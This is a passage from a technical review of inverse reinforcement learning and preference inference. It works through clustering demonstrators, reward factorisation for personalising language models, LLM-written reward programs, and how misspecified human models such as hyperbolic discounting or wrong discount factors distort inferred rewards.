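$$\begin{cases} n_k \times P(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{reward of group } k) & \text{for an existing group} \\ \alpha \times P(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{a newly drawn reward}) & \text{for a new group} \end{cases}$$

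where $n_k$ is the number of other trajectories in group $k$ and $\alpha$ sets how readily new groups form. It then adjusts each group's reward to fit its members and starts again.

For example, suppose the observer has found six people who take the dry path 90% of the time and three who take it 10% of the time. Let $\alpha$ be 1, and let a new group start with no preference. If a newcomer takes three dry walks, the weights for the two existing groups and a new one are $6 \times 0.9^3 \approx 4.37$, $3 \times 0.1^3 = 0.003$ and $1 \times 0.5^3 = 0.125$. The newcomer therefore has a 97% probability of belonging to the dry group, and the observer can use the reward already estimated from the other six people's walks.

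Suppose the newcomer has no preference between the paths and happens to take two dry walks and one muddy one. The same calculation gives a 76% probability that this person belongs to the dry group. After ten walks, five of each kind, the probability that the person belongs to a new group is 95%. So the method can recognise someone who fits no existing group, but three demonstrations are too few.

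Katupilla and Lakshminath tested their algorithm on a 10 by 10 version of Objectworld. Half of the 20 trajectories came from a simulated agent that liked red objects and disliked blue ones, and half from one with the opposite preferences. The algorithm found both groups and sorted every trajectory correctly. The inferred rewards were much less accurate. After all the weight vectors were scaled to length 1, the inferred weights were on average 1.36 away from the true ones, almost as far as two perpendicular vectors are from each other (1.41). The researchers also report an error of 1.19 for a single pooled reward, although they caution that the two figures measure different things.

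With a third type of agent, the algorithm found the right number of groups but often put trajectories in the wrong one, scoring 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That grid had no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue could only avoid red. On a grid with all the relevant colours, the score was 0.48, because two of the agents still took similar routes. The algorithm can't separate people with different preferences if those preferences lead to the same behaviour in the environment.

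### Describing a new person as a mixture

People rarely fall into clean groups. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents grouping as a trade-off, because a single reward for everyone is inaccurate and a separate one for each person is impractical. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, instead describe each person's reward as a weighted mixture of $J$ base rewards:

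$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is a request to a language model, $y$ is a possible response, and $\phi^j$ is the score that base reward $j$ gives the response. A neural network learns the base rewards from many people's choices between pairs of responses. For a new person, the method learns only the weights $\lambda_i^j$. The reward can therefore be as complex as a neural network, but the person only needs to supply enough data to fit a few numbers.

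Choosing the number of base rewards involves the same trade-off as choosing the size of any reward class. With 40 answers from each new person, using more than six base rewards helped little. Fifteen questions chosen to be informative worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method with 28 volunteers. Each compared 15 pairs of responses so that the method could learn their weights, then judged 15 more without knowing that these were the test. In the test, they preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57 to 77%).

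The base rewards in this test came from language models playing 84 users, each with two preset traits such as a liking for short answers. With simulated users of the same kind, personalised responses won 83% of comparisons after users gave only ten answers. The lower figure for the volunteers may reflect differences between real and simulated people, although the two tests also used different judges. The method can't learn that someone cares about a quality that no base reward measures, however many questions they answer.

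The simulated tests also included another method, which infers a hidden description of each user from their answers. It won 78% of comparisons after 5 answers and 80% after 10 and 20, while the mixture improved from 77% to 85%. So a strong prior can work well at first but limit how much later answers help.

### Rewards written as code

Some preferences are hard to learn from examples but short to write down. Binaryworld's rule, for example, is to count the blue squares and check whether there are four or five. A prior that favours short, sensible programs would make this rule plausible from the start. Language models can supply such a prior, because they are trained on a great deal of code and many descriptions of what people want.

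*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions in Python. The model receives expert and random trajectories, but no description of the task, and writes several candidate programs. The algorithm scores them by how well they separate expert states from the others, then gives the language model the states that a program misclassified and prompts it to improve the program.

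In BabyAI, a set of simulated tasks with doors, keys and balls, one demonstration produced rewards that were better than chance, and eight per task were enough for the rewards to separate expert states from the others perfectly. The table shows how often an agent succeeded after training on each reward.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | Ho and Ermon's method, 2,000 demonstrations |
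|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Open the matching door (new) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GRACE had one advantage in this comparison, because its programs read a grid of numbers giving each object's type and colour, while the other method had to work from images. Both methods counted only the last state of each demonstration as expert behaviour, which is enough to recognise a finished task but leaves out any preference about how to do it.

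Sapora and colleagues designed the tasks marked as new so that the language model couldn't have seen them in public code. On the matching door, GRACE's reward did less than half as well as the true one. This is only one task, but it suggests that the prior helps less with unfamiliar goals. Code also worked poorly for some kinds of input. For a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, GRACE's reward led to worse movement than an adversarial method with 200 demonstrations.

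### Checking a proposed goal with a planner

A program that fits the demonstrations may still misread the person's intention. If someone puts a mug on a coaster, the goal could be to clear a space, to protect the table or to keep the mug upright. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, compare such explanations by asking how rational the demonstration would be under each. Their method works from one to three demonstrations:

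1. It reconstructs the objects in the scene and how they moved.
2. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes programs that turn any scene into a list of goals, subgoals and constraints.
3. A planner works out how someone with each set of goals could have acted, and scores the program by how well it explains what the person did.
4. The vision-language model sees the scores and proposes better programs.
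5. After several rounds, the robot applies the best program to a new scene and plans its own movements.

The scores extend the soft choice model to plans. Each plan has a cost that takes account of how easily it could go wrong:

$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\text{average of } e^{-\beta\,\times\,\text{cost}} \text{ over sampled ways of carrying it out}\right)$$

An attempt that fails contributes zero to the average. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and one plan always works at a cost of 1, while another costs 0.5 but works in one sample out of ten. The values of $F$ are 1 and 2.8, so under the model the person chooses the reliable plan with probability 86%. A detour through some place is then evidence of a subgoal there, if a more direct plan would have been better without the subgoal.

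The method also favors specific explanations. Suppose one in ten sensible ways of putting down a mug leaves it on the coaster, and one in ten of those keeps it upright throughout. If the person intended both, a demonstration that does both is 100 times as probable as it would be if they only wanted to put the mug down. Three such demonstrations make the ratio a million, so a few can be enough if the right explanation is among the candidates.

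Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 kinds of simulated task, such as moving the largest triangle to one corner and the other triangles to another. On the 25 mainly spatial tasks, it succeeded in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scores, the vision-language model succeeded 19% of the time after one demonstration and 22% after three, so the extra demonstrations helped little. On a real robot arm, the full method identified the intention in three out of four household tasks from a single demonstration. Its plans for new scenes were correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, only 10% were correct after three.

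The method can't infer an intention that its planner can't express. The planner used here could only pick up, move and place objects, so it couldn't represent pouring or wiping. The method also can't infer an intention that the vision-language model never proposes, and the current system can't update that model from data. It would therefore choose the closest ordinary explanation for someone's unusual habits. The method calculates weights for several explanations, but the robot acts only on the best one.

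### Five demonstrations for a robot

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, looked for rewards that stay the same when a task's appearance changes. Their method, FLORA, tracks how the relevant objects move relative to one another and ignores their appearance. A language model writes a program that turns these movements into a measure of progress, and a separate optimiser tunes the numbers in it. FLORA uses three of the five demonstrations for tuning and the other two to check that the program generalises.

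FLORA uses this measure as the potential in a shaping term, which it adds to a signal for whether the task succeeded. The robot therefore learns from the demonstrations how to approach the goal, but someone must separately specify what counts as success. This is easier than inferring what the person wants.

The researchers trained the reward on opening one box, then changed the task and gave a real robot 30 minutes to practise with the same reward. The table compares FLORA with an earlier reward model that had also learned from a large collection of robot recordings.

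| Change | FLORA | Earlier reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Camera turned by almost 45 degrees | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| First new box | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Second new box | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In simulation, the researchers replaced the program with a neural network that received the same object movements. The network tracked progress in successful attempts slightly better than the program, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97. But when it had to rank successful, partly successful and random attempts, its correlation with the correct order was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program. From five successes, the network had learned to estimate how much time had passed, but not to recognise failure.

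The five demonstrations also have to be varied. On a lever-pulling task, demonstrations from the full range of positions gave a ranking score of 0.92 when the lever was in a new position, while demonstrations from an eighth of the range gave 0.17. The method still worked when three of the five demonstrations were clumsy, but the score fell to 0.13 when all five were.

FLORA assumes that progress never has to go backwards. If a peg jams, the robot should pull it out a little and try again, but the reward penalises this. A person who attaches four table legs in one order may not care about the order, yet the learned reward would discourage any other order. A prior about how tasks work can therefore lead the learned reward to treat a coincidence in a few demonstrations as a preference.

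### Language models that adapt to one user

Language models can also use a few examples of a person's choices directly, without a separate reward function. *FSPO* (2025) trains a model on many simulated users so that it learns to adapt to a new user from a few of their preferences. This is also meta-learning, with each simulated user as a training task, and it works for real people only if the simulated users are varied and realistic enough.

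General knowledge alone may not be enough to identify what is particular to a person. In *POPI* (2025), a language model reads four examples of a user's choices and writes a summary of their preferences. Its summaries were at first long and much the same for every user, but after extra training they were short and described what distinguished one user from another.

A person's preferences can also change after they give their first examples. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) simulated a user who preferred concise, casual answers for 250 interactions and then wanted detailed, professional ones. The model kept learning from the user's replies and quickly reversed what it had learned. A model that relied on a fixed set of early examples could not have detected the change.

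## What happens when people do not act as the model assumes?

Most of the methods so far assume that people take better actions more often and discount the future at a constant rate. The drivers in Levine and colleagues' highway test were following an explicit rule, so their errors were mostly slips, which the soft choice model allows for. By contrast, someone who keeps putting off a task makes the same error repeatedly. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Orsini and colleagues (2021) found detectable differences between human demonstrations and data simulated with the standard choice models.

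### A procrastinator at the gym

Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) points out that thirty days later, they sometimes take the $100 immediately instead of waiting a day for the $110. A constant discount factor can't explain this reversal, because it reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of waiting. Hyperbolic discounting can explain it, because it gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. With $k = 1$ per day, the $110 is worth slightly more than the $100 when viewed 30 days ahead (3.44 against 3.23), but less on the day the $100 is available (55 against 100).

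Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with a gym. Someone can buy a membership or go home. Having bought one, they can exercise or go home, and exercise brings a benefit one step later. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefit 30 and going home 0. With $k = 1$, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

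$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

At the gym door, the same exercise is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home looks better. A naive person doesn't foresee this change of mind, so they buy the membership and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't buy the membership. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Suppose the person is naive and chooses softly with $\beta = 1$. They buy a membership 73% of the time and, once they have it, exercise 27% of the time. The observer uses the ordinary soft choice model with no discounting and sets the reward for going home to 0. The observer then infers that the value of exercising, including its later benefit, is $\ln(0.27/0.73) = -1$. A membership therefore gives access to nothing better than going home, and the observer can explain the purchases only by giving the purchase itself a reward of $\ln(0.73/0.27)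 = 1$.

| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising, with its later benefit | 14 | −1 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

The inferred reward describes someone who enjoys buying memberships and dislikes using them. An assistant that acted on it would renew the membership and cancel the training sessions. Without discounting, buying a membership and not exercising is worth −1 to the person, while buying one and exercising is worth 13.

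The inference that the person prefers to go home is defensible, because at the gym door they do. Skalse and Abate note that there is no single answer to which policy is best for someone whose preferences change over time. But the person never enjoys buying memberships, so that part of the inference is wrong.

More demonstrations make the observer surer of the wrong answer, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the spread of the posterior. If the frequencies stay the same and the observer starts with a flat prior, the posterior probability that exercising is worth more than going home is about 6% after ten decisions at the gym door, about 0.4% after 30, and about one in a million after 100.

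### How a flexible reward hides a mistake

Suppose the observer knows that the membership is only a fee, with a reward of −1. The value of exercising is now the only unknown, and it has to be high to explain the purchases but low to explain the trips home. The best-fitting value is 0.73, which predicts that the person buys a membership 43% of the time and then exercises 68% of the time. The actual rates are 73% and 27%. After a few dozen visits, the observer could tell that the model was wrong.

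If the model can assign any reward to buying, it can fit the behaviour perfectly, but only by treating the mistake as something the person wants. A large enough reward class can do this with any behaviour. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that a reward with a separate value for every state and action can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, however irrational the person is.

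Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't solve the problem, because the person makes the same mistake in those. A prior that favours smooth rewards protects somewhat against isolated slips, but much less against procrastination, which happens whenever effort comes now and the benefit later. A Gaussian process or a neural network could easily learn that pattern as a general dislike of effort.

Even the correct choice model may not be enough. Suppose the observer knows that the person is naive and discounts hyperbolically. The true reward then fits, but so does one that gives 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the later benefit. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is widespread. In almost any task that ends within a fixed number of steps, the behaviour of a hyperbolic discounter leaves the reward too uncertain to determine the best policy under a constant discount factor.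 (The exception in this example is a factor of exactly 0.5, the weight the person gives to the next step.)

The gym example becomes solvable if the observer also knows that the fee is −1. Writing $e$ for the reward of exercising and $b$ for the later benefit, the two frequencies give

$$e + \tfrac{b}{2} = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 + \tfrac{e}{2} + \tfrac{b}{3} = 1$$

and the only solution is $e = -16$ and $b = 30$. The observer needs the right choice model and a fact that the demonstrations don't contain.

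### A wrong rationality coefficient

A wrong rationality coefficient does much less damage. If the gym observer assumed $\beta = 2$ instead of 1, the inferred rewards would be 0.5 for buying and −0.5 for exercising. Every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong coefficient is the only error in the soft choice model that always preserves the ranking.

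The scale still matters when an assistant has to weigh the inferred reward against something else. In the earlier example, assuming a coefficient of 1 instead of 2 doubled the walker's inferred value gap from 1.1 to 2.2. If the dry path had a toll that costs the walker 1.5, the assistant would pay it, although the walker would rather take the mud.

The result also requires the coefficient to be the same in every state. Suppose the walker chooses carefully in the morning, with $\beta = 2$, and carelessly in the evening, with $\beta = 0.5$. In the morning they avoid mud, which lowers their reward by 1, and in the evening they avoid stairs, which lower it by 2. An assistant that assumes $\beta = 1$ throughout infers reductions of 2 for mud and 1 for stairs. Given a choice between the two, it would pick the stairs, which the walker dislikes more.

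### Which other errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate also consider a looser standard, under which the inferred reward need only have the same optimal policies as the true one. The table shows which departures from its assumptions each choice model tolerates, given unlimited data and the correct discount factor and transition probabilities.

| Assumed choice model | Ranking of all policies survives if | Optimal policies survive if |
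|---|---|---|
| Soft choice with ordinary Q-values | Only the coefficient is wrong | Every action has some chance and the best ones are the most likely |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only the weight on entropy is wrong | No simple condition is known |
| Perfect optimality | Never | Never |

An observer who assumes soft choice can identify the better action if the person only picks it more often than any other. Suppose someone picks the better of two actions 60% of the time, whether it is better by 1 or by 5. The observer infers a gap of 0.4 in both cases and still identifies the better action. But an assistant that could help with only one of the two choices wouldn't know which mattered more. The procrastinator fails the condition, because the action they take most often at the gym door is the worse one when future rewards aren't discounted.

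Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. To measure their effect, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, scale and other changes that don't affect the ranking of policies. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Two rewards picked at random are almost always about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

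The proof relies on rewards that cancel under one discount factor but not under another. Suppose a walker's discount factor is 0.9, the observer assumes 0.91, and the walker's choices imply that a dry path with two legs is worth 2.3 more than a muddy one. One reward that fits these choices under the observer's discount factor gives 300 for the second leg of the dry path and a large penalty for the first. Under the walker's discount factor, the second leg contributes 270 instead of 273, so the muddy path is worth 0.7 more than the dry one.

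Skalse and Abate illustrate the role of transition probabilities with a grid where each step may slip diagonally. An action aimed right leads right, up and right, or down and right, each with a probability of one third. The action's average reward is 1 if all three moves earn 1, and also if moving straight right earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. If the ground stops being slippery, the best directions under these two rewards are opposite.

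These are worst cases. If each leg of the dry path has a reward of about −1, the wrong discount factor shifts the gap by only 0.01. Skalse and Abate accept that a restricted reward class might rule out the harmful examples, provided the true reward stays in the class. An expressive class is more likely to contain both the true reward and the harmful examples.

A small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. A walker with a reward gap of 0.01 takes the dry path 50.25% of the time, and one with a gap of −0.01 takes it 49.75% of the time. The distance between their rewards is nevertheless 1, the largest possible. A nearly indifferent walker loses little if the inferred preference is reversed, but one who cares a lot and chooses carelessly could lose much more.

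### Experiments with wrong human models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they begin with a negative theorem. For any data set with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

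The proof uses a deliberately strange demonstrator. In one example, a person with a particular reward is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around the one in the data. If the interval is narrow enough, the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's prediction, but the observed action is strong evidence for that reward, which the observer would dismiss.

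Their positive theorem excludes such spikes. It requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards, by at least a fixed amount $c$, as the reward parameters $\theta$ change. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence between the person and the model}$$

so halving the error in the human model halves the bound. For a person with the wrong discount factor, they bound the divergence in turn by a multiple of the error in that factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this second bound is about 9.1. A model that ignored the person and gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The theorem therefore shows that better human models tighten the guarantee, without showing that a particular model is good enough.

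Hong and colleagues then tested less contrived biases:

- **Grid worlds.** In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint with a reward of 1 or go on past lava to a goal with an unknown larger reward. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The person either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily.
- **Lunar Lander with simulated pilots.** The unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, or had not finished learning to fly.
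- **Lunar Lander with people.** Ten people flew the lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled flights. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

In the simulated tests, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the human model. In the test with people, the researchers started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in a model that imitated the human pilots. The inferred position improved steadily as they mixed in more of the imitation. The test shows that partial improvements to the human model help, but not how to achieve them, since a real observer has no such imitation to mix in.

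The two groups' results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward, while Skalse and Abate's examples depend on several rewards fitting the data equally well. The experiments also had only one unknown number each, which left little freedom to fit the person's mistakes by changing the reward. The experiments are good evidence for small reward classes, but they didn't test a reward with thousands of free weights.

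### Learning the biases from data

An observer who knows someone's bias can sometimes learn more from them than from a rational person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with two prizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the prizes from their choice, whereas an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

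Assuming the wrong bias can do harm, though. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

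Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias instead of assuming it. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy, much as a person's planning would. Since behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions:

1. The observer knows the person's reward in some tasks. The network first learns to plan like the person on those tasks. The observer then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour on the others.
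2. The person is close to optimal. The observer learns the planner and the rewards together, while pulling the planner towards optimal behaviour so that it doesn't end up pursuing the opposite of the reward.

The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around grids with good and bad squares, where a move sometimes took the agent sideways instead. Some agents discounted future rewards hyperbolically. The naive ones gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated ones took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it. Other agents were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would lead, or looked only a few steps ahead.

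Learning the planner produced better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this harmed the estimates far more than learning the bias improved them. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person usually worked better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases. Even if planning networks have improved a great deal since 2019, the method would still need demonstrations of many tasks by the same person, some of them with known rewards or near-optimal behaviour.

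### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also act suboptimally because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering that they enjoy thrillers. The paper studies two assumptions about how such a person learns.

The weaker assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run, which means that their average loss per step compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then predict that the best action is whatever the learner did last. If the learner's total loss after $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, the observer's total loss is at most $1 + f(T)$. When there are several states, the observer uses the learner's last action in each state, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of states.

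The observer can't learn how much better the best action is. A newcomer who tries both paths once and then always takes the dry one would do the same whether its reward was higher by 0.5 or by 5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating reward sizes, there is a learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time.

Under the stronger assumption, the learner chooses softly according to estimates that approach the true values. The observer can recover the sizes of the rewards by applying the soft choice formula to the observed frequencies, but has to know the rationality coefficient and fix the sum of the rewards in advance. Suppose a newcomer takes each path equally often for ten evenings and then takes the dry path 90% of the time. The true reward gap is 2.2, and the inferred gap is 0.85 after 20 evenings, 1.82 after 100 and 2.15 after 1,000. The early evenings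 matter less over time, but someone who gives only three demonstrations may still be learning throughout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that an algorithm can also keep the predicted soft policy close to the learner's eventual one.

### Using a limit on how wrong each person is

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the choice model altogether. The observer instead declares a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keeps every reward $r$ that satisfies

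$$\max_{d}\; r^\top d \;-\; r^\top d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Here $d_k$ lists the discounted share of time the demonstrator spends on each state and action, and the maximum is over all policies. Each new demonstrator can remove rewards from the set but never add any.

In the gym example, always buying a membership and going home falls short of the best plan by 14 under the true reward, without discounting. If the observer allows a shortfall of up to 14, the true reward stays in the set of possible rewards, but so does the false one that rewards buying and penalises exercise. The observer can exclude the false reward if a friend who wants the same things buys a membership and exercises, and the observer knows that the friend falls short by at most 0.5. Under the false reward, the friend's plan is worth 0 and the best plan is worth 1, so the friend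 would fall short by 1, which is more than 0.5.

Kim and colleagues prove that their method can recover the right set of rewards if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are small. It can also succeed even if no demonstrator is near-optimal, as long as their different shortcomings together rule out every seriously wrong reward. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where their method comes arbitrarily close to the right set, while maximum entropy inference and a method based on rankings of demonstrators keep a fixed error. Maximum entropy inference tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including common mistakes.

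The declared limits replace the choice model, and they must be valid. If the observer had set the procrastinator's limit at 5, the method would have ruled out the true reward, and adding more people later could not have restored it. An observer probably could not know that limit without already knowing a good deal about what the person wants. All the demonstrators must also share one reward. A constant reward always fits, so the method needs further conditions to select a useful one.

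### Preferences or beliefs?

A surprising choice may come from an unusual preference or from a false belief. Take the frozen pond again, where the ice holds one time in ten, a failed crossing is worth −5 and the dry path is worth 1. If the walker crosses half the time, the soft choice model implies that crossing and the dry path have the same expected value for them. At least two explanations fit:

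| | Believed chance that the ice holds | Value of a successful crossing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Unusual preference | 10% | 55 | 1 |

An observer who assumes that the walker knows the true odds arrives at the second explanation, and an assistant might then encourage the walker to cross.

As Rawat and Rust describe them, both economists' models and inverse reinforcement learning assume that people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. To separate beliefs from preferences, an analyst therefore needs another source for one of them. Economists often assume that beliefs match the true probabilities, which is more plausible for a daily commute than for a rare event. They can also ask people what they expect to happen, or look for choices where the outcome is certain. For example, if the council built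 a safe bridge over the pond, an analyst could distinguish a value of 5 from one of 55 by seeing whether the walker would give up something worth 10 to use it.

A model can also learn people's beliefs along with the reward. According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues (2018) found that modelling what people believe about how a system moves made the inferred rewards more accurate. All these approaches still assume that people act sensibly on their beliefs. The standard economic model also has a constant discount factor, so it would misread the procrastinator in the same way as before.

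### Asking as well as watching

Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, as Ibarz and colleagues (2018) did for Atari games by adding people's comparisons. A comparison can cover outcomes the person would never bring about on their own. For example, an observer can ask the walker at the fork whether they would rather stay where they are than walk home.

Comparisons can also remove some of the effect of timing. Suppose the observer asks the procrastinator to choose between two plans that both start 30 steps from now. One is to buy a gym membership and exercise, and the other is to buy it and go home. The effort and the benefit are almost equally distant, so exercising is worth 0.41 more, and a soft chooser picks it 60% of the time. At the gym door, the same person exercises only 27% of the time. But a preference this weak takes about 70 answers to establish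 with 95% confidence, because each answer provides at most one bit of information.

If someone corrects a robot by pushing its arm 10 cm lower, the observer learns that lower is better. But if the person wanted it 30 cm lower and couldn't reach any further, an observer who assumes that every height was available would wrongly conclude that 10 cm was ideal. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error, in which the observer is wrong about the options the person had. Its effects can be catastrophic in some cases. The same error can occur with demonstrations. If someone takes the dry path on three evenings because the muddy one is fenced off, those walks don't show which path they prefer.

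A plain statement can cover cases that nobody has demonstrated. A robot told to "keep away from the wasps' nest" learns about a place that careful people never visit, and "I want to exercise more" is direct evidence against a reward that penalises exercise. But neither statement gives an amount, and people leave out exceptions that seem obvious to them. They may also describe what they think they ought to want. Advice about actions can also rest on false beliefs, so someone who recommends crossing the pond may just be mistaken about whether the ice will hold.

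Statements and actions can also conflict. If the procrastinator asks in the morning for help with exercising but goes home from the gym in the evening, an assistant has to decide whether to act on the request or the behavior. Recording more mornings and evenings would make both patterns clearer but would not settle which one to act on.
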